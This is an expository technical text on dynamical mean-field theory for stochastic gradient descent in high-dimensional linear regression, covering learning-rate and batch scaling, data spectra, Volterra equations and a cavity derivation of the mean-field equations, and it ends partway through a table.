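# Dynamical mean-field theory for the training dynamics of SGD in high-dimensional linear models

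## Linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is a method from statistical physics for predicting how a very large system of interacting, partly random variables evolves in time. It replaces the system with closed equations for a few averages. In machine learning, the variables are a model's weights during training, and linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is one of the simplest cases. Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of measured features. SGD finds the weights by adjusting them at each step using a small random batch of training examples. Loss curves from runs on different random data sets differ visibly when there are a few dozen features, but they nearly coincide when there are thousands of features and thousands of samples. One can then compute the common curve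 without running SGD.

### The model and the update

Let $n$ be the number of training samples and $d$ the number of features. Sample $i$ has a feature vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries and a label $y_i$, and the feature vectors form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. The labels follow a linear rule with noise,

$$y = X\theta^* + z .$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the unknown vector of true weights. The entries of $z$ are label noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of $X$. The entries of $X$ are independent with mean zero and variance $1/d$, so each data vector has squared length about 1. The mean square of the true weights is $\rho^2 = \|\theta^*\|^2/d$. The noiseless label $x_i^\top\theta^*$ then has variance $\rho^2$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho^2/\sigma^2$. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi,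 2026) uses the same scaling. Its theorems allow non-Gaussian entries of $X$, provided their tails are no heavier than Gaussian tails, up to a constant.

Training starts from $\theta^0 = 0$ and aims to minimise $\frac{1}{2n}\|X\theta - y\|^2$. At update $k$ the algorithm picks a batch $\mathcal{B}_k$ of $B$ samples uniformly at random and sets

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_k} x_i\,(x_i^\top\theta^k - y_i),$$

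where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. The bracket is the residual, the model's prediction on a sample minus that sample's label. Each sample in the batch thus pushes the weights along its own feature vector, in proportion to the current error on it. Since the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training vectors, and this will matter when there are fewer samples than features.

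The theory describes the proportional limit, in which $n$ and $d$ go to infinity while $n/d$ tends to a fixed number $\delta$. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, explain why this regime is the interesting one. If $n/d \to 0$, the model has far more parameters than data, and gradient methods quickly fit the training set for most reasonable losses. If $n/d \to \infty$, training behaves as though it had access to the whole population, which is much easier to analyse. Fitting the data differs from learning the rule only between these two extremes.

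The noise strength is $\tau = \eta/B$. The rescaled time after $k$ updates is $t = \eta k/d$, because the loss takes on the order of $d$ updates to change noticeably.

### One pass, many passes and gradient flow

An epoch is $n/B$ updates, enough to use each sample once on average. It lasts $\tau\delta$ in rescaled time. Because the algorithm draws every batch afresh, "on average" is a real qualification. A given sample escapes $n$ single-sample draws with probability $(1-1/n)^n \approx 1/e$, so that, as Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) note in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, the first epoch touches only about 63 percent of the data. Some samples come up twice or more. (Many software libraries shuffle the data and run through it in order instead, which is a slightly different algorithm.)

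One-pass SGD, also called online or streaming SGD, uses each sample for a single update. The current weights are therefore independent of the next sample, and the expected squared residual on that sample is exactly the error on fresh data. Multi-pass SGD, which is more common in practice, draws repeatedly from a fixed training set. Once a sample has been used, the weights depend on it, so its residual is smaller on average than that of a fresh sample, and its next update depends on its earlier ones. This reuse causes most of the mathematical difficulty and all of the difference between training and test error. When $\delta$ is very large, multi-pass SGD behaves like one-pass SGD, because a small batch from a huge data set almost never contains a sample that has already been used.

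Gradient flow is what remains of SGD when the step size vanishes and the sampling noise disappears with it:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\delta}X^\top(X\theta - y).$$

The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so gradient flow gives the drift of SGD. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, prove that the high-dimensional limit of SGD reduces to gradient flow as the rescaled step size tends to zero, but differs from it at any fixed positive value. At the learning rates people use in high dimensions, a prediction of the loss curve therefore has to account for the noise, which is more than a small perturbation of gradient flow.

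### Losses, overlap and norm

The training loss and the test loss are mean squared errors, both without the factor $1/2$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\|X\theta - y\|^2, \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\,(x^\top\theta - y)^2,$$

where the expectation in $R$ runs over a fresh pair $(x,y)$ from the same distribution. Two further numbers describe the weights themselves, the overlap $m$ with the true weights and the norm $q$:

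$$m = \frac{\theta^\top\theta^*}{d}, \qquad q = \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{d}.$$

Together they fix the test loss. The residual on a fresh sample is $x^\top(\theta-\theta^*) - z$. On squaring it and averaging, the cross term vanishes because $z$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$. The first term gives $\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/d$ because the entries of $x$ are uncorrelated with variance $1/d$. Hence $R = \|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/d + \sigma^2$, the form that Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) use in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, a teaching review of the method. Expanding the square gives

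$$R = q - 2m + \rho^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

At the start $m = q = 0$ and $R = \rho^2+\sigma^2$. The smallest possible value is $\sigma^2$, which requires $m = q = \rho^2$. In between, it helps to split the excess over $\sigma^2$ into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$R - \sigma^2 = \left(\rho - \frac{m}{\rho}\right)^2 + \left(q - \frac{m^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

The first bracket is signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is weight it has put in useless directions. Take $\rho^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and suppose training has reached $m = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$. Then $R = 0.55$, of which 0.25 is irreducible noise, 0.16 is missing signal and 0.14 is useless weight. This split can be quite different in two runs with the same test loss, which is a reason to predict $m$ and $q$ as well as $R$.

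No such identity exists for the training loss, because the step that removed $x$ from the formula assumed that $\theta$ was independent of $x$, but $\theta$ depends on the training samples.

### Why averages stop fluctuating

The excess test loss $e = \|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/d$ is an average over $d$ coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, the law of large numbers would settle the matter, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. They are not independent, because every update moves all of them at once. The argument survives, though, and one can see why by following a single update with batch size 1, where $\eta = \tau$. If the algorithm draws sample $i$ with residual $r_i$, the excess loss changes by

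$$\Delta e = -\frac{2\tau}{d}\,r_i\,x_i^\top(\theta-\theta^*) + \frac{\tau^2}{d}\,r_i^2\,\|x_i\|^2 .$$

Both terms are of order $1/d$, and one unit of rescaled time contains $d/\tau$ updates, so their average parts add up to a change of order one. Their random parts partly cancel, leaving a remainder of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The second term is always positive, so it accumulates over the updates. Sampling noise therefore adds a steady positive contribution to the change in the loss, proportional to the squared residuals, while the random fluctuations of the loss vanish as $d$ grows.

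As $d$ grows, the distribution of the weights across coordinates converges to a deterministic limit, and so does any average such as $m$, $q$ or the losses, but each individual weight still varies from run to run, however large $d$ is.

In simulations, Paquette and colleagues ran SGD ten times at each of several problem sizes on a random least-squares problem with a small penalty on large weights, with $n = 0.9d$ and a constant learning rate. The band containing 80 percent of the runs narrows onto a single deterministic curve as the problem grows. Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) had earlier proved a theorem for multi-pass SGD with a fixed step size in *SGD in the Large*. It shows that the largest gap between the random training loss and its limiting curve, over any fixed stretch of time, tends to zero in probability as $d$ grows. The theorem does not cover runs whose length in epochs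 grows with $d$.

### The eigenvalues of the data

For one-pass SGD the formula for $\Delta e$ nearly finishes the job. The fresh sample is independent of $\theta$, so the average of $r_i\,x_i^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$ is $e$ and the average of $r_i^2$ is $R = e+\sigma^2$. Dividing by the time step $\tau/d$ gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + \tau R ,$$

an equation in which the loss now determines the loss a moment later. With a fixed training set the first average involves the data again, through the sample covariance matrix

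$$S = \frac{1}{\delta}X^\top X .$$

This matrix estimates, from $n$ samples, how the features vary together. The factor $1/\delta$ makes its average equal to the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. A finite sample spreads the eigenvalues around 1, and this spread persists in the proportional limit.

Learning is faster along eigenvectors of $S$ with larger eigenvalues. Gradient flow obeys $d\theta/dt = -S(\theta-\theta^*) + \frac{1}{\delta}X^\top z$, so without label noise the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The training data do not vary along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and neither gradient flow nor SGD moves along them when started from zero.

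Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting distribution in 1967. As $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d \to \delta$, the spectral distribution $\mu$ of $S$ has the density

$$\mu(x) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{(\lambda_+-x)(x-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi x}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\right)^2,$$

between the two edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. If $\delta < 1$, there is in addition a lump of mass $1-\delta$ at exactly zero. That lump is elementary: $n$ samples span at most $n$ of the $d$ directions. The mean of the distribution is 1 and its variance is $1/\delta$. Some values:

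| $\delta = n/d$ | lower edge $\lambda_-$ | upper edge $\lambda_+$ | share of eigenvalues at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 5.83 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | none |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | none |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | none |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | none |

At $\delta = 2$ the fastest direction converges about 34 times as fast as the slowest. The worst case is $\delta = 1$, where the lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero and some directions take arbitrarily long to converge. With 100 samples per feature, all directions converge at nearly the same speed, and the population picture is a fair approximation.

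The distribution $\mu$ is all that the theory needs to know about $X$ here, because the eigenvectors of $S$ point in directions unrelated to $\theta^*$, so each of them carries on average an equal share of the signal. For gradient flow without label noise this gives the whole test curve at once:

$$R(t) = \rho^2\int e^{-2xt}\,d\mu(x).$$

With half as many samples as features, half the mass of $\mu$ is at zero and the loss levels off at $\rho^2/2$. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare simulations of gradient flow at $d = 1000$ with limiting curves of this kind and find close agreement. Paquette and colleagues write the same law in terms of $d/n$, the inverse of $\delta$, and put a factor of $1/2$ in front of the loss, so their curves are half as high.

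### Volterra equations

A Volterra integral equation gives an unknown function at time $t$ as a known term plus a weighted integral of the function's own past:

$$f(t) = g(t) + \int_0^t K(t-s)\,f(s)\,ds .$$

The function $K$ is the memory kernel, the weight that the equation puts on each past value. Since only values before $t$ enter the integral, a computer can solve the equation by marching forward from $t=0$. Some cases one can do by hand. Take $g(t) = e^{-bt}$ and $K(u) = a\,e^{-bu}$:

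$$f(t) = e^{-bt} + a\int_0^t e^{-b(t-s)}f(s)\,ds \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(t) = 1 + a\int_0^t F(s)\,ds \quad\text{with } F(t) = e^{bt}f(t),$$
$$\text{so } F(t) = e^{at} \quad\text{and}\quad f(t) = e^{-(b-a)t}.$$

The known term alone decays at rate $b$. The feedback slows the decay to $b-a$, and if $a$ exceeds $b$, the function grows without limit.

One-pass SGD without label noise is an instance of this example. Integrating $de/dt = -2e + \tau R$ with $\sigma^2 = 0$ gives the equation above with $b = 2$ and $a = \tau$, up to the factor $\rho^2$, so $R(t) = \rho^2 e^{-(2-\tau)t}$. The known term is the loss under gradient flow, and the integral is the accumulated sampling noise, which enters at each time in proportion to the current loss and then decays. Training converges only if $\tau < 2$. For multi-pass SGD, Paquette and colleagues proved that the training loss also obeys a Volterra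 equation, whose kernel is a mixture of decaying exponentials, one for each eigenvalue in $\mu$.

### Where the theory comes from

DMFT began with spin glasses, magnetic materials in which random and conflicting interactions keep the atoms from settling into a simple order. Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius worked out how these materials relax in 1981 and 1982. Cugliandolo (2023), in *Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods*, describes two equivalent forms of the theory. The first is a closed set of equations for a correlation function and a response function, each of which depends on two times. The correlation function measures how closely the state at one time resembles the state at another, and the response function measures how the state reacts to a small earlier push. The second form follows one representative variable, driven by a random force and a term that depends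 on the variable's own past, both determined self-consistently. Condensed-matter physicists use the same name for a related method, mostly for systems in equilibrium.

For a long time, physicists derived the dynamical mean-field equations without proof. From 1995 on, Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet proved them for some spin-glass models, but their techniques relied on the thermal noise in those models and so did not carry over to plain gradient descent.

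Around 2020, physicists applied the method to learning algorithms. In *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) used it to study SGD on a problem of sorting clouds of points into two classes. They tracked the overlap, which they called by its older name from magnetism, magnetization, and described DMFT in general as a heuristic method. Because ordinary SGD loses its noise as the step size goes to zero, they had to modify the algorithm so that each batch persisted for a while.

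In 2021, Celentano and colleagues gave the first proof of the DMFT equations for gradient flow on random data. They cut time into small steps, related the stepped dynamics to a class of algorithms with known high-dimensional limits, and then let the steps shrink. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, proved the discrete-time equations for SGD, provided that each batch is a fixed fraction of the data set. Proofs for small batches, the usual case in practice, came in 2026, when Fan and Wang treated SGD directly and Nishiyama and Imaizumi independently treated a diffusion that approximates it. For linear regression, Nishiyama and Imaizumi recover, up to a change of time units, the Volterra equation that Courtney Paquette's group derived without DMFT in 2021, using random matrix theory.

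## Setting the scales of step size, batch size and time

Papers that compute the loss curve of SGD on linear regression agree on the curve but write it in different units of time, step size and loss, so mixing the units of two papers gives a wrong prediction. The units also reflect a choice about how the learning rate should change as $n$ and $d$ grow. Only one scaling keeps both the learning and the sampling noise in the limit, because the noise vanishes if the learning rate is too small and the weights blow up if it is too large.

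### One weight over one epoch

A single weight shows which scaling this is. Update $k$ changes the $j$-th weight by

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_k} x_{ij}\,r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on sample $i$. The residuals are of order one and the entries $x_{ij}$ are of order $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose that the residuals keep their values for a whole epoch. This is crude, but it suffices for orders of magnitude.

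A given sample enters a given batch with probability $B/n$, so the average change per update is $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_{ij}r_i$, now with a sum over the whole training set. An epoch contains $n/B$ updates, which gives

$$\text{mean change over an epoch} = -\tau\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,r_i .$$

The sum has $n$ terms of size $1/\sqrt d$, but they mostly cancel, so it does not grow with $n$. Each residual contains $x_{ij}(\theta_j-\theta^*_j)$, and together these contribute $(\theta_j-\theta_j^*)\sum_i x_{ij}^2 \approx \delta(\theta_j-\theta^*_j)$ to the sum. The rest of the residual is nearly unrelated to $x_{ij}$, so its terms have almost random signs and add up to about $\sqrt{n/d} = \sqrt\delta$ times a typical residual. Both parts are of order one.

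For the variance, note that $x_{ij}^2$ averages $1/d$ and $r_i^2$ averages $L$, so the products $x_{ij}r_i$ have mean square $L/d$. The mean of $B$ of them, drawn without replacement, has variance $\frac{L}{Bd}\cdot\frac{n-B}{n-1}$. Multiplying by $\eta^2$ and by the $n/B$ updates of the epoch gives

$$\text{variance over an epoch} = \tau^2\,\delta\,L\,\frac{n-B}{n-1}.$$

The mean change is proportional to $\tau$ and the variance to $\tau^2$, and the other factors are of order one as long as $B$ is well below $n$. For $\delta = 2$, $L = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the weight moves about a fifth of the way to $\theta_j^*$ in one epoch, plus a random change with standard deviation 0.14.

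Both effects stay of order one only if $\tau$ tends to a fixed positive number, so the learning rate $\eta$ must scale in proportion to the batch size. Fan and Wang call this the critical scaling. Under it, $\eta$ grows like $n^\alpha$ when the batch size does, and stays constant when the batch size is fixed.

In the units of ordinary software the same rule looks different. Standardised features have variance 1, not $1/d$. Dividing them by $\sqrt d$ and multiplying the weights by $\sqrt d$ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the learning rate by $d$. If $\eta_{\text{raw}}$ is the learning rate for standardised features, then

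$$\eta = d\,\eta_{\text{raw}},\qquad \tau = \frac{d\,\eta_{\text{raw}}}{B},\qquad t = \eta_{\text{raw}}\,k .$$

The critical learning rate is therefore of order $B/d$, so doubling the number of features at a fixed batch size halves it. If the data vectors have a different length, their mean squared length replaces $d$ in the formula for $\tau$. If the software minimises the mean squared error without the factor $1/2$, its gradients are twice as large, and $2\eta_{\text{raw}}$ replaces $\eta_{\text{raw}}$.

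### Smaller steps

Suppose instead that $\tau$ tends to zero as the problem grows. Then almost nothing happens in one epoch, and training has to run for $1/(\tau\delta)$ epochs to cover one unit of rescaled time. Over that stretch the mean change adds up to order one, but the variance adds up to only

$$\tau^2\delta L\cdot\frac{1}{\tau\delta} = \tau L ,$$

which tends to zero, and the weights follow gradient flow. Fan and Wang arrive at the same count from their limiting equations, where the mean square of the random term is proportional to the rescaled learning rate. For batches of order $n^\alpha$, gradient flow is the right limit whenever $\eta$ is much smaller than $n^\alpha$.

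How small $\tau$ must be depends on the accuracy one wants. The one-pass decay rate is $2-\tau$, so gradient flow overestimates it by about 5 percent at $\tau = 0.1$ and by a factor of two at $\tau = 1$.

In the older theory of SGD, which keeps $n$ and $d$ fixed while the step size shrinks, the noise always disappears along with the step size. In the proportional limit, the critical learning rate for standardised features also tends to zero, but the number of weights that receive noise grows as the step shrinks, and their combined effect on the loss stays of order one. Paquette and colleagues draw this contrast in their 2022 paper on homogenization, whose limiting diffusion keeps its noise without a vanishing learning rate.

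The same paper considers schedules in which the learning rate falls during training. Rescaled time is then $t = \frac1d\sum_k \eta_k$. The classical schedule $\eta_k = 1/k$ makes the steps far too small here. With $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 5{,}000$ and single-sample batches, a hundred epochs are a million updates. The learning rates sum to about 14, so $t$ reaches only 0.003 and the weights hardly move. The paper proposes $\eta_k = n/(n+k)$ as the high-dimensional counterpart. This gives $t = \delta\ln(1+k/n)$, or about 9.2 after the same hundred epochs, while $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.01. The paper's theorems allow any schedule that is a bounded continuous function of $k/n$.

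### Why the batch size drops out

Apart from the factor $(n-B)/(n-1)$, the mean and the variance depend on $\eta$ and $B$ only through their ratio. The reason is geometric. Two different data vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions: $x_i^\top x_l$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, whereas $\|x_i\|^2\approx 1$. An update with a batch containing sample $i$ changes the residual on that sample to

$$r_i' = r_i - \tau\|x_i\|^2 r_i - \tau\sum_{l\in\mathcal{B},\,l\neq i} x_i^\top x_l\,r_l \;\approx\; (1-\tau)\,r_i ,$$

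because the sum over the rest of the batch is only of order $\sqrt{B/d}$. Each sample corrects its own error almost as if it were alone in the batch. One update with a batch of $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ therefore does the same as $B$ single-sample updates with learning rate $\eta/B$.

The calculation also shows that $\tau$ is the fraction of a sample's error that one visit removes. At $\tau = 1$ the visit removes all of it, and at $\tau = 2$, the convergence limit of one-pass SGD, the visit flips the sign of the error without changing its size.

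In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette and colleagues derived the exact dependence on $B$ by following the squared error of the weights along each singular vector of the data. Two given samples enter the same batch with probability $\frac{B(B-1)}{n(n-1)}$, so the batch size appears in the rate of change only through the fraction $\frac{B-1}{n-1}$. This fraction slightly reduces the sampling noise and multiplies an additional term, the square of the mean change over an epoch. The fraction is zero for single-sample batches. For $n = 10{,}000$, it is about 0.005 when $B = 50$ and about 0.1 when $B = 1{,}000$.

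This formula suggests that any batch that is a vanishing fraction of the data gives the same limit. The 2021 theorem covers only batch sizes $B \le n^{1/5-\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon > 0$. For a million samples, $n^{1/5}$ is about 16, so by that measure the theorem excludes many commonly used batch sizes. The 2022 homogenization paper treats only $B = 1$ and cites the earlier work as a reason to expect the same behaviour for larger batches.

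Fan and Wang closed the gap in 2026 by proving that, when $B \approx \bar\kappa n^\alpha$ and $\eta \approx \bar\eta n^\alpha$, the limit is the same for every $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Their result holds for many nonlinear models as well as for linear regression. The constants $\bar\kappa$ and $\bar\eta$ appear separately in their equations, but $\bar\kappa$ only sets the unit of time, so after time is rescaled the equations depend on the two constants only through the ratio $\tau = \bar\eta/\bar\kappa$. They note that this fits earlier experiments, in which the behaviour of SGD seemed to depend more on the ratio of learning rate to batch size than on the batch size itself.

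Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested their equations, which contain only $\tau$, on logistic regression with $n = 2048$ and $d = 1024$. They varied $\tau$ through the learning rate, with the batch size fixed at 10, and their predicted error curves agreed well with the average of ten runs. The experiment therefore supports the role of $\tau$ but does not test whether the batch size matters on its own.

### Batches that are a fixed fraction of the data

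The argument fails when $B = bn$ with $b$ fixed. An epoch then consists of $1/b$ updates however large the data set is. At the critical scaling, $\eta = \tau b n$, so a single update moves each weight by an amount of order one, and rescaled time jumps by $\tau b\delta$. The limit is therefore a discrete-time recursion. The two corrections from the previous section also remain in the limit: the sampling variance is multiplied by $1-b$, and the squared mean change enters with weight $b$. At $b = 1$ there is no sampling noise, and the dynamics are gradient descent with a finite step size, which differs from gradient flow.

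With $B = bn$, shrinking the steps to recover a continuous curve sends $\tau$ to zero and removes the noise. The persistent batches of Mignacco and colleagues avoid this problem. For batches of a tenth of the data or more, the discrete equations of Gerbelot and colleagues are a better choice than the small-batch curve.

### Translating the symbols

Each entry in the table below uses one paper's notation, except that $\delta$ always means $n/d$. Time as that paper measures it is written $s$. The entries assume a constant learning rate, initialization at zero, and independent features of equal variance.

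| Quantity | Paquette and colleagues, 2021 | Paquette and colleagues, 2022 | Fan and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared length of a data vector | $d$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\delta = n/d$ | $1/r$ | no symbol | $\gamma$ |
| batch size $B$ | $\beta$ | 1 | $\kappa$ |
| noise strength $\tau$ | $\gamma/\delta$ | $\gamma$ | $\bar\eta/\bar\kappa$ |
| one unit of $s$ | 1 epoch | 1 epoch | $\bar\kappa$ epochs |
| rescaled time $t$ | $\gamma s$ | $\gamma\delta s$ | $\bar\eta\delta s$ |
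| signal $\rho^2$, label noise $\sigma^2$ | $R$, $\tilde R$ | $R$, $\tilde R$ | $\mathbb{E}[(\theta^*)^2]$, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]$ |
| training loss $L$ | $2\psi_0$ | $2\Psi/\delta$ | $2\times$ the average of $\frac12(\hat y-y)^2$ |

Nishiyama and Imaizumi need no column, because $\tau$, $\delta$, $t$ and the losses without the factor $1/2$ are theirs.

The letter $\gamma$ is a step size in both papers by Paquette and colleagues, but the two step sizes differ by a factor of $\delta$, and for Fan and Wang $\gamma$ is not a step size. The factor arises because the 2021 paper divides its step size by $n$ and sums the gradients over the batch instead of averaging them. In the 2022 paper, however, $\delta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and $\beta$, which was the batch size in the 2021 paper, is the vector of true weights.

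The training loss in the 2021 paper is half the mean squared error. In the 2022 paper, the training loss $\Psi$ is half the sum of squared errors over all samples, and the labels are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so $L = 2\Psi/\delta$. That paper's main example of a test quantity is half the squared distance between the learned and true weights, which equals half the excess test loss $R - \sigma^2$.

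Suppose a run uses $n = 10{,}000$ samples, $d = 5{,}000$ standardised features, batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.008 on the loss with the factor $1/2$. (In a library that omits the factor, the same run has a learning rate of 0.004.) Then $\delta = 2$ and $\eta = 5{,}000\times 0.008 = 40$. The learning rate $\eta$ is this large because the rescaled features have typical size 0.014. The noise strength is $\tau = 40/50 = 0.8$. An epoch takes 200 updates and lasts $200\times 0.008 = 1.6$ units of rescaled time, which equals $\tau\delta$.

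This run has $\gamma = 1.6$ and $r = 0.5$ in the 2021 paper's notation, and $\gamma = 0.8$ in the 2022 paper's. In Fan and Wang's notation, a single run does not determine the exponent $\alpha$. Taking $\alpha = 0$ gives $\bar\kappa = 50$ and $\bar\eta = 40$, while $\alpha = 1/2$ gives $\bar\kappa = 0.5$ and $\bar\eta = 0.4$. The ratio $\bar\eta/\bar\kappa$ is 0.8 in both cases. Using $\gamma = 0.8$ in the 2021 formula by mistake gives the curve of a run with $\tau = 0.4$, half the actual noise strength, and places the end of the third epoch at $t = 2.4$ instead of 4.8.

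The starting loss is a quick check on the conversion. With $\rho^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, training starts at $L = 1.25$, so the 2021 curve should start at 0.625 and the 2022 curve at 1.25. The 2022 value equals $L$ only because $\delta = 2$; at $\delta = 4$ it would be 2.5.

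## Deriving the mean-field equations for one weight and one residual

A training run has $d$ weights and $n$ residuals. Each weight moves in response to every residual, and each residual depends on every weight. DMFT replaces this coupled system with two random processes, one for a typical weight and one for a typical residual, which influence each other only through averages. Physicists derive such processes with a cavity argument, in which they remove one element from the system, put it back, and calculate how the rest reacts. In linear regression, the element can be a training sample, which gives the process for a residual, or a feature, which gives the process for a weight.

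### A clock for each sample

With the squared loss it is easiest to follow the weight errors $v_j = \theta_j - \theta_j^*$, which start at $-\theta_j^*$. The residual on sample $i$ is then

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^d x_{ij}v_j - z_i .$$

Whenever a batch contains sample $i$, that sample moves the weights by $-\tau x_i r_i$. Call this a visit, and let $N_i(t)$ be the number of visits up to rescaled time $t$. Each sample gets one visit per epoch on average, and an epoch lasts $\tau\delta$, so visits come at an average rate of $1/(\tau\delta)$. Now give each sample a clock $Z_i(t) = \tau\delta N_i(t)$. It jumps forward by $\tau\delta$ at every visit and stands still in between, so on average it keeps pace with $t$. In this notation SGD is

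$$dv_j = -\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,r_i\,dZ_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual just before the visit. If every clock ran smoothly, $dZ_i$ would equal $dt$ and the equation would be gradient flow. All the sampling noise therefore sits in the irregularity of the clocks. The derivation needs only a few facts about them: they run at speed 1 on average, they are independent of the data and (nearly) of one another, and their next step does not depend on the past.

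### Adding one sample

Run SGD without some sample, and call the missing sample 0. The weight errors $v_j(t)$ in this run know nothing of $x_0$. The sum

$$\omega(t) = \sum_{j=1}^d x_{0j}\,v_j(t)$$

therefore has many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it is Gaussian, jointly at any set of times. Its covariance between times $t$ and $s$ is $\frac1d\sum_j v_j(t)v_j(s)$, which tends to a deterministic function $C_v(t,s)$. This sum is the Gaussian field on the sample. If the weights never reacted to sample 0, its residual would be $\omega(t) - z$.

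Once sample 0 is in the training set, each visit to it adds a push of $-\frac1\delta x_{0k}r_0\,dZ_0$ to every weight $k$. Let $\chi_{jk}(t,s)$ be the change in weight $j$ at time $t$ per unit of extra push on weight $k$ at time $s$. All the past pushes together change the residual at time $t$ by

$$-\frac1\delta\int_0^t\Big(\sum_{j,k}x_{0j}\,\chi_{jk}(t,s)\,x_{0k}\Big)\,r_0(s)\,dZ_0(s).$$

The responses $\chi_{jk}$ belong to the system without sample 0, so they too are independent of $x_0$. In the double sum the $d$ terms with $j=k$ add up to the average $\chi_v = \frac1d\sum_j\chi_{jj}$, because $x_{0j}^2$ is $1/d$ on average. The other terms, about $d^2$ of them, have size $d^{-3/2}$ and random signs, so their total is only of order $1/\sqrt d$. Dropping the index 0 gives the process for one residual:

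$$r(t) = \omega(t) - z - \frac1\delta\int_0^t\chi_v(t,s)\,r(s)\,dZ(s).$$

The sum of the field and the label noise has variance $C_v(t,t)+\sigma^2$, which equals the test loss $R(t)$. A sample that training never visits has the same residual distribution as a fresh sample. The difference between training and test error comes entirely from the integral, which physicists call the reaction term.

Immediately after a push the response $\chi_v(s,s)$ is 1, so a visit changes the residual by $-\frac1\delta\cdot\tau\delta\cdot r = -\tau r$. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a visit removes the fraction $\tau$ of a sample's error. The equation also describes how SGD partly undoes this correction as it fits the other samples. For example, suppose $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 0.8$, and a visit lowers the residual from 1 to 0.2. Half a unit of rescaled time later, $\chi_v$ has fallen to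 0.64, so the correction has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.51. If the field has not changed, the residual is back at 0.49.

For the squared loss, the two sums are the only approximation in the response formula. With the visits held fixed, each update is linear in the weights, so the effect of an added push is exactly proportional to its size.

### Adding one feature

The argument for a weight runs the same way with rows and columns exchanged. Run SGD without feature 0 and record how hard each sample has pushed so far:

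$$A_i(t) = \int_0^t r_i(s)\,dZ_i(s).$$

These accumulated pushes are independent of the new feature's values $x_{i0}$. Their total contribution to the new weight is $-\frac1\delta\sum_i x_{i0}A_i(t)$, which is again a sum of many small independent terms, so it is Gaussian. Its covariance is $C_A(t,s)/\delta$, where $C_A(t,s)$ is the average of $A_i(t)A_i(s)$ over the samples. We call this Gaussian process $U(t)$ and its rate of change the force $u(t)$.

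The new weight also acts on the samples. Its error $v$ shifts residual $i$ by $x_{i0}v(t)$, and this has a direct and a delayed effect. The direct effect is a push back on the weight of

$$-\frac1\delta\sum_i x_{i0}^2\,v\,dZ_i = -v\,dt ,$$

because $\sum_i x_{i0}^2$ is close to $n/d=\delta$ and the clocks average out over $n$ samples. The delayed effect arises because all the other weights respond to the shifted residuals and so change them further. Let $\chi_r(t,s)$ be the average change in a sample's residual at time $t$ per unit of shift in its field at an earlier time $s$. By the same counting of terms as before, the delayed push is $-\int_0^t\chi_r(t,s)v(s)\,ds$ per unit of time. The process for one weight error is therefore

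$$v(t) = -\theta^* + U(t) - \int_0^t\Big[v(s) + \int_0^s\chi_r(s,s')\,v(s')\,ds'\Big]ds .$$

The response $\chi_r$ starts at $-1/\delta$ because later updates counteract any shift in a residual. The memory term therefore has the opposite sign to the direct pull and weakens it. When one weight has an error, the training residuals change, the other weights move to compensate, and the residuals then reflect only part of the error. This compensation works only on the training samples. It is strong when there are few samples per feature and vanishes as $\delta$ grows.

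In one epoch, SGD uses each sample about once, and that update removes a finite fraction of the sample's error, so the residual jumps. Each weight receives $n$ updates in the same time, each of order $\tau/\sqrt d$, so it does not jump. The sum of these updates is Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual updates.

### The closed system

The two processes contain four unknown functions, and the processes themselves determine these functions:

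| Function | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $C_v(t,s)$ | $\mathbb{E}[v(t)v(s)]$ | how closely the weight errors at two times resemble each other; at $t=s$, the excess test loss |
| $\chi_v(t,s)$ | $\mathbb{E}[\partial v(t)/\partial u(s)]$ | how much of a push on a weight at time $s$ is left at time $t$ |
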